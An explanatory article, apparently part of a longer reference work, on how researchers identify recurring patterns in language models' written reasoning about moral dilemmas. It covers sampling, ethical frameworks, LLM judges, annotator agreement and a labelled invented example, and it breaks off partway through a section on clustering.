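# Chain-of-thought patterns in language models' value judgments

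## Written reasoning and questions of value

A chain of thought (CoT) is the step-by-step text that a large language model writes before it gives an answer. Researchers first used such text to raise models' scores on arithmetic and logic problems. Models now also write chains of thought when answering moral questions, such as whether a doctor should break a patient's confidence to prevent harm. Researchers collect the recorded texts, called traces, and look for recurring patterns in which considerations a model cites, the order in which it cites them, and the verdict (final judgment or choice) it ends with.

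### How a model writes a chain of thought

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these single steps:

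$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the earlier tokens, whether a person typed them or the model generated them. If a model writes two hundred words about the patient's safety and then a verdict, those words are part of the input it uses to compute the verdict.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after a question and let the model write. They then pasted the question and the model's text into a second prompt, which ended with "Therefore, the answer is" for the model to complete. Accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

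The order of reasoning and answer matters. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced the method of asking for a chain of thought by putting worked examples in the prompt, and they ran two controls on arithmetic problems. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. In both, the model did about as well as it did with no reasoning, so the benefit came from writing words before the answer.

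These results are about arithmetic, though. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Kojima and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6% when the model reasoned first. Because the model conditions its answer on the reasoning it has written, that text can change the answer. Researchers need separate experiments to measure the text's faithfulness, which is how far it reflects what actually produced the verdict.

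### Prompted reasoning and reasoning models

In both 2022 studies, the model reasoned because the prompt told it to or showed it how. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by DeepSeek-AI, describes how such training works.

The first version, R1-Zero, received questions in mathematics, coding and logic, with an instruction to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For each question it generated 16 outputs. A program gave each output a reward for a correct answer and a reward for using the tags, and then compared it with the rest of its group:

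$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If all 16 outputs use the tags properly and four of them are correct, the correct ones get an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6. Training then makes outputs like the correct ones more probable and outputs like the others less probable. The rewards did not depend on the content of the reasoning, but the traces grew longer over training, the model began to re-examine its earlier steps, and its use of the word "wait" rose sharply at one point.

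A moral dilemma has no correct answer that a program can check. For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI therefore added reward models, networks trained to score text, to handle general questions. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and it scored the entire response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek-AI also began R1's training with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style. The developers therefore partly shaped how R1's reasoning on moral questions reads, which was much less true of R1-Zero.

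Studies have to treat ordinary models and reasoning models differently. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) told ordinary models to fill in a "Scratchpad" before deciding. They asked reasoning models only for the decision and used the trace that came with it, though for many commercial models outsiders get only a summary of the trace. They also had ordinary models give the decision first and the reasons second. Such reasons are a post-hoc explanation, and under the formula above they cannot have influenced a verdict the model had already written. With the field named "Scratchpad", most models still reasoned first when the prompt put the decision first, so the researchers had to rename it "Reasoning".

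### Sampling

A program can pick the next token in several ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same question can produce different traces.

A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The model computes a raw score $u$ for each token, and Holtzman and colleagues give the rule that turns scores into probabilities at temperature $t$:

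$$p(\text{token } l)=\frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{k}\exp(u_k/t)}$$

If a model has only two candidates for the next word, "lives" with a score of 2 and "rights" with a score of 1, it writes "lives" 73% of the time at temperature 1. That rises to 88% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 62% at temperature 2. Many studies also exclude improbable tokens by sampling only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to some threshold, often 0.95.

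A small difference early in a reasoning trace can grow because everything that follows is conditioned on it. With the same model and prompt, a trace that starts with the number of lives at stake and one that starts with rights may reach opposite verdicts. Results in mathematics indicate how much samples can disagree. On a 2024 competition paper, R1-Zero averaged 77.9% with single samples but 86.7% when DeepSeek-AI took the most common answer among several, an improvement that was possible only because some samples disagreed.

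On a moral question, a vote of this kind identifies only the model's most frequent verdict. This is still useful because a single trace is one sample from a distribution and may be unusual. Samway and colleagues took five samples per question from ordinary models at temperature 1.

### What makes a question value-laden

A question is value-laden when its answer depends on what matters or what is right, not only on facts. For example, two people who agree on every medical fact can still disagree about whether euthanasia is morally acceptable. By contrast, facts alone can settle how many patients ask for euthanasia each year.

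In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked models of that year more than 8,000 value-laden questions, deliberately including topics on which people mostly agree. The models' answers stayed fairly consistent when the researchers reworded or translated a question, but less so on disputed topics such as euthanasia than on undisputed ones such as Thanksgiving. Consistency under rewording is different from consistency across repeated samples.

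Samway and colleagues used dilemmas that are almost purely questions of value. A self-driving car's brakes fail, it will kill one of two groups, and the model has to say which group the car should save. The prompt supplies all the facts, and they don't settle the choice.

In arithmetic, the usual way to check a trace is by its final answer. A right answer is good evidence of sound reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had ended in the correct answer and found that 48 were also logically and mathematically correct, while the other two had reached it by luck. A wrong answer is a reason to look for an error. A verdict on a moral dilemma supports neither inference, because a careful argument and a careless one can reach the same verdict, and two careful arguments can reach opposite ones.

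*MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas designed to score the reasoning itself. Experts in moral philosophy wrote a list of criteria for each dilemma, such as naming a particular risk or weighing two competing values, and gave each criterion a weight from −3 to +3. To test the scoring, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for one side of 30 dilemmas and another group argued the opposite side. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. This mainly confirms that the scoring is neutral between verdicts, as intended, but it also means that a high score is no evidence that the verdict is right.

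Some moral benchmarks have an answer key. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) used Moral Stories, in which a model picks the better of two actions, one labelled moral and the other immoral. GPT-5 picked the action labelled moral 98.8% of the time. On Social Chemistry 101, where models rate everyday behaviour on a five-point scale, the three models they compared matched the key only 50% to 57% of the time. "Accuracy" on such tests means agreement with the people who made the labels, and on Social Chemistry 101 it is hard to know how many of the mismatches are errors and how many are reasonable disagreements.

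### Five ethical frameworks

Because questions of value have no answer key, many researchers describe the kinds of moral reasons given in a trace. They take their labels from normative ethics, the philosophical study of what makes actions right or wrong. *MoReBench* uses five ethical frameworks, which Huang and colleagues also adopted. The case of the doctor who could break a patient's confidence to prevent harm shows how the frameworks differ.

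Utilitarianism is the most prominent form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an action right or wrong. For utilitarians, the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of good over bad for everyone affected, counting each person's welfare equally. A utilitarian doctor would compare the harm an action could prevent with the harm it would do to the patient and to public trust in medicine.

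Deontology is the view that we have duties that do not depend only on outcomes. In Immanuel Kant's version, it is wrong to act on a principle that you could not consistently want everyone to act on, or to treat a person merely as a means. The doctor would ask whether she could consistently want all doctors to break their promises of confidentiality whenever it seemed useful.

Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, begins with character. A virtue ethicist asks what an honest, brave and compassionate person with good practical judgment would do in the doctor's place. A virtue is often a middle point between two faults, as courage is between cowardice and recklessness.

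The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism bases right and wrong on what people can justify to one another. An action is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. The strongest complaint that any one person could make is what counts, so small gains to many people do not cancel a serious burden on one person.

Contractarianism sounds similar but starts from self-interest. In David Gauthier's version, moral rules are those that rational bargainers pursuing their own gain would agree to because cooperation leaves them all better off. Patients and doctors might accept a rule of secrecy with an exception for grave danger if each side did better under it than with no rule.

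Not every study uses all five. Samway and colleagues sort traces into only consequentialist and deontological considerations, and they acknowledge that some considerations could fit either category. In all of these studies, the labels describe the text. A sentence about the number of lives saved may be labelled utilitarian, but that is not enough to establish that the model follows a utilitarian theory.

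### LLM judges and agreement between annotators

Samway and colleagues collected 425,600 responses averaging 136 words, or roughly 58 million words in total. With this much text to label, they used an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's text, as most researchers in this area do. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the reasoning and a list of 16 moral considerations with a one-line description of each. It wrote a short analysis and then named the considerations it found, the most relevant first.

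Judges can also be used for other tasks. The judge in *MoReBench* answers yes or no to each criterion, while the one Huang and colleagues used divides 100 points among the five frameworks for every step of a trace.

A judge model makes mistakes, so researchers compare a sample of its labels with human ones. About 85% of the labels Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matched those of human annotators (precision 0.845), and it found about 86% of the labels the humans had given (recall 0.859). These figures are decent, but they come from a few dozen responses by two models, and the study applied the judge to 85 models.

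The human labels need checking as well, since two careful readers may disagree about what a passage appeals to. The simplest measure is how often they agree, but annotators who labelled at random would sometimes agree too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

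Suppose two annotators read 100 traces and mark whether each one appeals to fairness. Both say yes to 40 traces and no to another 40. They disagree on the remaining 20, with each annotator saying yes to ten of them. They therefore agree on 80% of the traces. Each said yes half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

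If fairness is rare, the two annotators might both say yes to five traces and no to 85, while each alone says yes to another five. Agreement rises to 90%. But each annotator now says no 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa drops to 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A study that reports only percentage agreement can therefore look much more reliable than it is, particularly for labels that seldom apply.

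In *MoReBench*, two experts who graded the same responses reached a kappa of 0.75 on whether each criterion was met. Samway and colleagues report a slightly higher 0.808, but their two annotators had only eight responses in common, so changing a single label could shift the figure considerably. Kappa also cannot detect an error that both annotators share, such as when both follow instructions that assign a consideration to the wrong framework.

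## What a chain-of-thought pattern is

A chain-of-thought pattern is a feature of the content, order or form of reasoning steps that recurs across many traces. For example, if a model answers the same question about medical confidentiality many times and usually mentions the duty of secrecy before the danger to other people, that ordering is a pattern.

Researchers have no standard definition of "chain-of-thought pattern". The definition above combines what different studies measure, and some of those studies use "pattern" more narrowly. In *Expanding Reasoning Potential in Foundation Model* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a pattern is a single kind of step, such as checking a boundary case. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) looks for recurring short sequences of labelled passages. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025)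 looks for traits that distinguish one model's traces from another's. A habit that every model shares would not distinguish them, but it still counts as a pattern under the definition above.

Under this definition, the traces compared can be repeated samples from one model on one question, or they can come from many questions and several models. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) analysed 9,831 traces in which three reasoning models judged who was at fault in everyday conflicts posted on Reddit. According to an LLM judge, the models re-checked or reconsidered their reasoning in 45.8% of the traces. When one model did this on a conflict, other models did it on the same conflict 85.2% of the time. Whether a model reconsiders its reasoning therefore depends heavily on the conflict, which a study of one model on one question could not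 have shown.

There is also more than one way to count traits. Chen and colleagues first recorded only whether a trait appeared in a trace, then how often. A trace that mentions fairness six times has one occurrence by the first count and six by the second. When they compared the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, using frequencies made the two 3 to 14% easier to tell apart. The definition sets no minimum frequency either, so reporting the share of traces that show a regularity is more informative than declaring that a pattern exists.

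### Content, order and form

Content patterns concern which rationales appear. Samway and colleagues listed 16 rationales after reading about 100 responses to self-driving-car dilemmas and noting the considerations that came up, such as saving the larger number or protecting the vulnerable. A list made this way suits the dilemmas it came from, so a study of medical dilemmas would need a different one. Theirs has a label for saving people with dependents but none for keeping a promise or respecting a patient's privacy.

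Order patterns concern the sequence in which considerations appear. Huang and colleagues call the sequence of ethical frameworks in a trace a "moral reasoning trajectory", and they check whether the dominant framework changes from one step to the next. Two traces that contain the same considerations can still differ in order, for example if duty comes before harm in one and after it in the other.

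Form patterns concern what a step does in the reasoning, whatever its subject. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) describes four such behaviours in models that solve number puzzles:

- Verification: checking a result.
- Backtracking: abandoning a failed approach for another.
- Subgoal setting: proposing an intermediate target.
- Backward chaining: working back from the desired outcome.

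The paper also gives a reason to keep form separate from content. A little training on examples of these behaviours helped models improve during later reinforcement learning, even when the solutions in the examples were wrong.

Form labels need careful definitions because studies can use the same label for different things. Under the labelling instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a step is backtracking only if it reverses course, and verification if it only checks something. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use "verification" more broadly, to include reconsidering an initial leaning. If a model writes "But is it fair to end her career over this?" and then changes its mind, the change could be labelled backtracking under the *Apriel-Reasoner* instructions, while the whole passage would be verification under Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's definition. Their 45.8% figure for verification is therefore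 not comparable with a verification rate from mathematics.

In another form pattern, early commitment, the trace states a verdict in its opening steps and keeps it. Some researchers use similar terms for a change that isn't visible in the text. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated how strongly a model favoured its final answer at the end of each reasoning step. They found that the model typically switched from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps left the answer's probability unchanged. A trace may still read as undecided after this "commitment boundary", and a form label can only record where the text first states the verdict.

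### Patterns in mathematical reasoning

Zhang and colleagues wanted to select better training data for mathematics. They define a reasoning pattern as an "atomic cognitive operation" that applies across many kinds of problem, and a pattern chain as the ordered sequence of patterns in one trace:

$$C=[\rho_1,\rho_2,\dots,\rho_n]$$

Each $\rho$ is one pattern, and the same pattern can appear more than once in a chain. The language model DeepSeek-V3 read each trace and wrote out its chain. The model's instructions gave examples of patterns but no fixed list, so it made up names as it went.

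One problem lists the 2,015 fractions 2/2016, 3/2015 and so on up to 2016/2, and asks whether three of them can have a product of 1. They can, because 2/2016 × 2016/2 × 1009/1009 = 1. In English translation, the chain for one trace on this problem is:

1. Pattern recognition and structural analysis
2. Equation establishment and transformation
3. Symmetry analysis and special value verification
4. Proof by contradiction and no-solution exploration

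The instructions asked for atomic patterns and ruled out names containing "and", but all four names contain it, so the labels are evidently less atomic than the definition requires. Zhang and colleagues compared models on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and counted 6,487 patterns in DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions. Those two years have only 60 problems, so many of the names presumably overlap.

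This method relies on correct answers at several points. To build a reference set, Zhang and colleagues had several strong models answer each question, took the majority answer as correct, and kept only the traces that reached it. They define a "correct pattern" as one that has appeared in a trace with a correct answer. They then selected training data whose chains resembled those in the reference set. Training on this data raised average accuracy on the two AIME exams by 9.58 percentage points compared with training on the unselected pool.

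A researcher could label the steps of a moral trace in the same way, but would have no correct answer to use in selecting traces. Keeping only the traces that agree with the majority verdict would discard the minority's reasoning, which may be just as good, and a "correct pattern" would then mean one that tends to accompany the popular verdict. The researcher could still measure how often a pattern occurs and which verdicts accompany it. Whether the pattern is a good way to reason is an ethical question, which is why *MoReBench* needed experts to write its scoring criteria.

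Even verification means something different in a moral trace. In algebra, a model can substitute its solution back into the equation to see whether it works. On a moral question, the model can check its verdict against the facts or consider another reading of them, but neither can prove the verdict right.

### What a pattern is not

A reader may remember a trace in which a model reverses its verdict halfway through, but would need more samples to know whether the model does this half the time or once in a thousand runs.

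A **value profile** is a model's set of preferences, which researchers can compute from its verdicts alone. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups to save, told them to reply with only "A" or "B", and calculated how often they chose each group. Two models that both save the younger group 70% of the time would have identical profiles, even if one cited the years of life at stake and the other the vulnerability of children. Profiles can also change with the prompt. Short cues, most of them a single sentence such as "I personally would prefer to save" one group, shifted choice rates by 12 to 18 percentage points on average across three benchmarks.

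**Post-hoc explanations**, the reasons a model gives after its verdict, can also show regularities, but not necessarily the same ones as the reasoning before it. Samway and colleagues found more deontological rationales in reasoning before the decision and more consequentialist ones in explanations after it, so pooling the two would misdescribe both. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) uses a similar term, "post-hoc rationalization", for reasoning constructed backwards from the answer. Such reasoning can appear before the answer in the text, in which case the labeller has to judge from the wording whether the model worked backwards.

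Huang and colleagues told models to reason in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from multiple perspectives, and form a judgment. The prompt therefore imposed the four-step structure of the reasoning traces. In an earlier trial with no set number of steps, 60.9% of responses had four, so the template was close to what the models usually did. But the wording of a step can also influence its content. Utilitarian reasoning rose at the third step in all three models, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the phrase "multiple perspectives" may have encouraged it. One way to test this would be to reword that instruction and see whether the rise remains.

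A chain-of-thought pattern can mean a mechanism inside the network. A label describes text, and the computation behind that text may be organised differently. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely the two correspond in mathematics. GPT-5 labelled each passage of reasoning with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula or drawing a deduction. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's hidden representations, the lists of numbers the network computes as it processes each token.

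For the model Qwen3-8B, this classifier scored 0.937 on new passages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier using only the words scored 0.849, and one using only the passage's position in the trace scored 0.718. The labels therefore correspond to something in the network beyond word choice and position. This is a correlation, though, and Jeong and colleagues do not present their labels as a full account of the model's computation. Similarly, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) uses terms from human cognition only as "descriptive templates" for what appears in the text.

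### Two hard cases

Two models can reach the same verdict through different chains of thought. Huang and colleagues describe two models that judge whether a doctor should break confidentiality to prevent harm, and both conclude that disclosure is justified. One weighs consequences at every step. The other starts with a duty not to disclose, then considers character, and finishes with costs and benefits.

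These models would have the same value profile, but under the definition above they show two different patterns, provided that each chain recurs across traces. The patterns are regularities in the text, so they differ even if the difference is only rhetorical and each model would have reached the same verdict whatever it wrote. That may be the case, and it would be an objection to using the patterns to explain the verdicts.

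Two traces can follow the same pattern and reach opposite verdicts, because the definition of a pattern doesn't include the verdict. For example, both might cite confidentiality, then danger, then a milder alternative, but one ends in disclosure and the other in silence. Their shared labels can't explain the difference, which may come from how much weight each trace gives to the danger or from the random sampling of a few tokens near the end.

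Finer labels, such as "treats the danger as grave", might separate the two traces. But if the labels are too fine, every trace has its own chain and no patterns are left. Researchers have to choose a level of detail, and some patterns will appear only at certain levels.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, found something close to this second case. They used an LLM judge to sort more than 600 responses from 13 models into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of responses, and the average stage ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 across six quite different dilemmas. Because the stage barely varies, it can't explain much of the variation in verdicts. However, two responses at the same stage may appeal to different principles, so the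 reasoning may vary more than the stages do.

Kasat and colleagues also report "moral decoupling", in which some models gave high-stage arguments for choices that fit a lower stage. This finding is harder to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, and people at the same stage can defend opposite choices.

### An invented example: the school-bus driver

The model, traces and numbers in this example are invented. A doctor's patient has seizures and still drives a school bus. A researcher asks a model whether the doctor should report the patient to the licensing agency, and samples ten traces. The researcher uses three labels: Secrecy for the duty of confidentiality, Danger for the risk to the children or other road users, and Alternative for a milder measure, such as persuading the patient to stop driving.

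| Sequence of labels | Number of traces | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy → Danger → Alternative | 5 | Report in 4, do not report in 1 |
| Secrecy → Danger | 2 | Report in both |
| Danger → Secrecy | 1 | Report |
| Danger | 1 | Report |
| Secrecy → Alternative | 1 | Do not report |

The researcher notices that Secrecy usually comes before Danger and stores this as a pattern record, which describes the pattern and the data it came from.

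| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | "Model M", release of 3 March |
| Prompt | "A patient has had two seizures this month. She drives a school bus and refuses to stop. Should her doctor report her to the licensing agency without her consent? Think it through, then answer 'Report' or 'Do not report'." |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1; ten samples; no refusals and no discarded samples |
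| Steps | One sentence per step; neighbouring steps with the same label merged |
| Labels | Secrecy, Danger and Alternative, as defined above; an LLM judge assigned them and one person checked all ten traces |
| Sequence | Secrecy before Danger, whatever else the trace contains |
| Verdict | Report in 6 traces, do not report in 1 |
| Share of traces | 7 of 10 |

Each field affects what the pattern means. If the prompt had told the model to consider confidentiality first and safety second, the order would be a template supplied by the prompt. With greedy decoding, the ten traces would be identical. The sequence rule matters because the longer chain of Secrecy, Danger and Alternative appears in only five traces, and one of those ends in the opposite verdict.

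The record should also include discarded samples. When a model refused to answer or broke the required format, Samway and colleagues tried again, up to ten attempts in total. Without a record of such retries, readers could not tell how often the model had refused to answer.

The same ten traces contain a content pattern too, since Danger appears in nine of them. There may also be a form pattern. If the two traces that begin with Danger both state the verdict in their first sentence, that could be early commitment, but two traces are too few to tell.

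Even seven out of ten traces is weak evidence of how common the pattern is, because a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 40% to 89%. These traces also give little evidence that the pattern is related to the verdict. The model chose "Report" in six of the seven traces with the pattern and in two of the three without it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

### From the record to the reasoning

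Someone who reads this record might conclude that the model usually favoured reporting because it weighed the danger to the children against the patient's confidentiality. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The labels accurately describe the text.
2. The pattern is stable, and not an accident of one prompt or a few samples.
3. The text affects the verdict.
4. The text affects the verdict through the content that the label names.

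If all four are true, the record shows why the model judged as it did.

Identifying a pattern depends on accurate labels. If the judge had also applied the Danger label to sentences about the patient's own risk of injury, traces with that label might have weighed her safety against her privacy without mentioning the children. A researcher who deleted every "Danger" sentence in a later experiment would then delete sentences about her own risk by mistake.

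**Stability.** The prompt mentions the patient before the school bus. If the researcher reversed this and the model then began with Danger, the record would mostly reflect the wording of the question. Verdicts can also change with the set-up. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that asking for an explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8% of verdicts on the same conflicts, while repeating a question changed about 8%. This premise is needed because the record is meant to support a general claim about how the model judges this kind of case. Explaining a single verdict doesn't require it, since a verdict can have an explanation even if nothing like it happens again.

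**Effect on the verdict.** A model's answer may be fixed before its text reveals it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, researchers could often read the final answer from a model's internal activity well before it appeared in the trace. The result was different on GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, so the effect seems to depend partly on difficulty. If the school-bus case is easy for the model, the verdict may be fixed before the model writes its sentences about secrecy and danger.

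Kasat and colleagues suggest that this premise could also fail if training rewards principled moral language and a model learns to produce it regardless of what drives its choices. Accurate labels and a stable pattern wouldn't rule this out, because a learned style could be very stable.

**Effect through the named content.** If deleting the Danger sentences changes most verdicts to "Do not report", those sentences affect the verdict, but perhaps not because they mention danger. Each one might have ended with "so the doctor must act", which almost states the verdict. Or deleting any sentence of the same length might have had the same effect. A better test would replace each Danger sentence with an equally long and urgent sentence about something else, and check whether the verdict still changes.

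The fourth premise implies the third, because text can't affect a verdict through its content without affecting the verdict. Separating them is still useful, since an experiment can show that the text affects the verdict without showing which feature of the text is responsible.

Even if all four premises are true, the cited considerations may not be the only cause of the verdict. The model still has the original question as input when it writes its answer, so a phrase in the question such as "refuses to stop" could push the verdict towards reporting independently of the reasoning.

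## How patterns are extracted from reasoning text

A researcher produces a pattern record like the one for the school-bus case in six stages: choosing questions, sampling traces, cutting the traces into steps, labelling the steps, combining the labels into counts or sequences, and comparing some labels with human ones. A poor choice at any stage can create a pattern the model doesn't have or hide one it does.

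### Choosing questions and collecting traces

If every case in a study involves a doctor with a secret, confidentiality will look like a consideration the model generally favours, even if it appears often only because of the cases. Leaving out questions also limits what the results cover. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* dropped common-sense questions from its comparison of correct and incorrect traces because DeepSeek-R1 answered almost all of them correctly, so its main results describe mathematics.

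Researchers sometimes also select among the traces they have sampled. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested models on ten types of simple inference. To study the style of the reasoning, they took up to two correct and two incorrect traces per type from each of two models. This gave annotators a mix of successes and failures, but incorrect traces could make up half of a model's sample for a type it rarely got wrong. How often a label appears in such a sample therefore doesn't show how often it would appear in the model's ordinary output.

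The instructions given to a model can also shape what annotators find. Ozeki and colleagues told the ordinary model to reason step by step. They told the reasoning model to reply with a single word and used the trace it wrote before answering. Any difference in style between the two sets of traces may come partly from these instructions.

### Cutting traces into steps

The simplest way to split reasoning text into steps is to cut wherever the model leaves a blank line. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* does this, as does *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026), a method for stopping a model's reasoning early to save computation. Steps in *TRACES* averaged between 28 and 46 tokens, depending on the model and the test. One model took 14 steps on average for a simple word problem and 469 for a problem from the AIME competition.

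If reasoning traces are split at blank lines, the number of steps depends on a model's formatting habits, so a model that writes long paragraphs will seem to take fewer steps. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, 82.2% of the paragraphs received exactly one label, which suggests that most held one kind of reasoning. When the researchers split 100 traces into sentences instead, they got about 1.63 times as many pieces, and the main patterns stayed broadly the same.

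That robustness may not carry over to moral traces, where one paragraph can hold several considerations. Here is how one of the ten invented school-bus traces might read:

> A doctor owes her patient secrecy, and this patient spoke in confidence. But a seizure at the wheel could kill the children on the bus. Could the doctor first persuade the patient to stop driving? The patient has already refused, so the doctor should report her.

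Cutting at every sentence gives five steps:

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| A doctor owes her patient secrecy, and this patient spoke in confidence. | Secrecy |
| But a seizure at the wheel could kill the children on the bus. | Danger |
| Could the doctor persuade her to stop driving first? | Alternative |
| She has already refused. | Alternative |
| So the doctor should report her. | None (verdict) |

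After merging neighbours with the same label, the researcher gets the sequence Secrecy → Danger → Alternative.

Splitting the text at the blank line gives only two steps, and the first contains both Secrecy and Danger. If the scheme allows only one label per step, the judge has to drop one of them. If it always keeps Danger, the pattern "Secrecy before Danger" disappears, although the text hasn't changed. If the scheme allows several labels per step, both are recorded but their order is lost.

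A single sentence can also contain two considerations, as in "Although she spoke in confidence, the children could die." Some researchers therefore use rules that split such sentences into smaller chunks with one idea each.

### Labelling with a fixed taxonomy

A taxonomy is a list of labels with definitions. One of the broadest comes from Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, who drew 28 "cognitive elements" from research on human thinking. They sorted these into four groups:

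- Properties that valid reasoning has to keep throughout, such as logical coherence.
- Controls that monitor and steer reasoning, such as self-awareness and goal management.
- Ways of organising information, such as by cause and effect or as a hierarchy.
- Operations on that information, such as verification, backtracking and abstraction.

The first version of the study covered 171,485 traces from 17 models and 54 recordings of people thinking aloud, according to The Decoder's news article *New study maps how AI models think and where their reasoning breaks*. The current version covers 192,000 traces from 18 models and 1,346 human traces. The human traces cover 30 problems that the models also solved.

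The findings changed along with the data. The Decoder reported that models used a narrower set of elements on ambiguous tasks, such as moral dilemmas, and mostly reasoned sequentially from the given facts. In the current version, people also use fewer elements on ill-defined problems, so the narrowing alone doesn't distinguish models from people. People and models still differ in self-monitoring and the other controls, where their trends go in opposite directions.

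Li and colleagues also looked at how the elements fit together. In successful traces on dilemmas, models first isolated the competing positions, then generated possible resolutions and worked out the consequences of each. Telling the strongest models to follow this structure raised their accuracy on dilemmas by 18.8 percentage points, but weaker models lost accuracy when given this kind of guidance. Here too, "accuracy" means agreement with the standard the evaluators chose.

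General taxonomies like this one leave out moral content. In the school-bus case, "a seizure at the wheel could kill the children" and "if doctors report patients, other patients will hide their seizures" both link a cause to an effect. They could get the same label for causal organisation, yet they support opposite verdicts. Studies of value judgments therefore need labels for the considerations themselves, such as the 16 rationales that Samway and colleagues used.

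#### Broad and narrow categories

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* sorts reasoning steps into 17 categories in five groups (analysis, inference, judgment, suggestion and reflection). Its corpus contains 277,534 labelled steps from mathematical traces. Experts labelled 9,841 of them and an LLM judge labelled the rest.

The researchers used a process modelled on evolution to improve the judge's instructions and bring its judgments closer to the experts'. A language model looked at the judge's mistakes, wrote tips for avoiding them, and then combined pairs of instructions that had worked well. The researchers' program discarded the versions that produced the least agreement with the experts.

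They also tested whether 17 categories were more informative than the five broader groups. With only the five groups, "suggestion" showed no significant overall difference between correct and incorrect traces. The narrower categories showed differences in timing that the broader groups had hidden. On average, models proposed hypotheses 35% of the way through correct traces and 47% of the way through incorrect ones, and recalled analogies at 40% and 48%, respectively.

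#### Letting a model propose the labels

Belkhiter and colleagues started without a list of step types. They gave traces from two models working on mathematics problems to GPT-4o-mini and asked it to name the type of each step in its own words. It produced 162 different names for one model's 3,840 steps and 179 for the other's 3,057. The researchers then merged names with similar meanings by hand until 13 types remained. For example, "Backward Calculation" and "Assumption Checking" became Verification.

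Merging by hand involves judgment. In Belkhiter and colleagues' examples, the name "Confirmation" was merged into Verification for one model and into Self-Talk for the other. GPT-4o-mini later relabelled steps using the finished list, so this inconsistency needn't affect the final counts. But a researcher who merged names separately for each model and counted the results without relabelling could create an apparent difference between two models that behave alike.

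### Grouping similar steps by clustering

Clustering starts without any labels. A program groups pieces of text that have similar meanings, and the researcher then looks at each group to see what its texts have in common.

Some researchers have applied clustering to what they call a "global chain of thought", a large collection of traces from one model on one prompt. For each of several puzzles, they sampled 1,000 traces and cut them into chunks. An embedding model turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program then measured the similarity of two chunks by the angle between their vectors $a$ and $b$:

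$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and chunks with unrelated meanings tend to score much lower.

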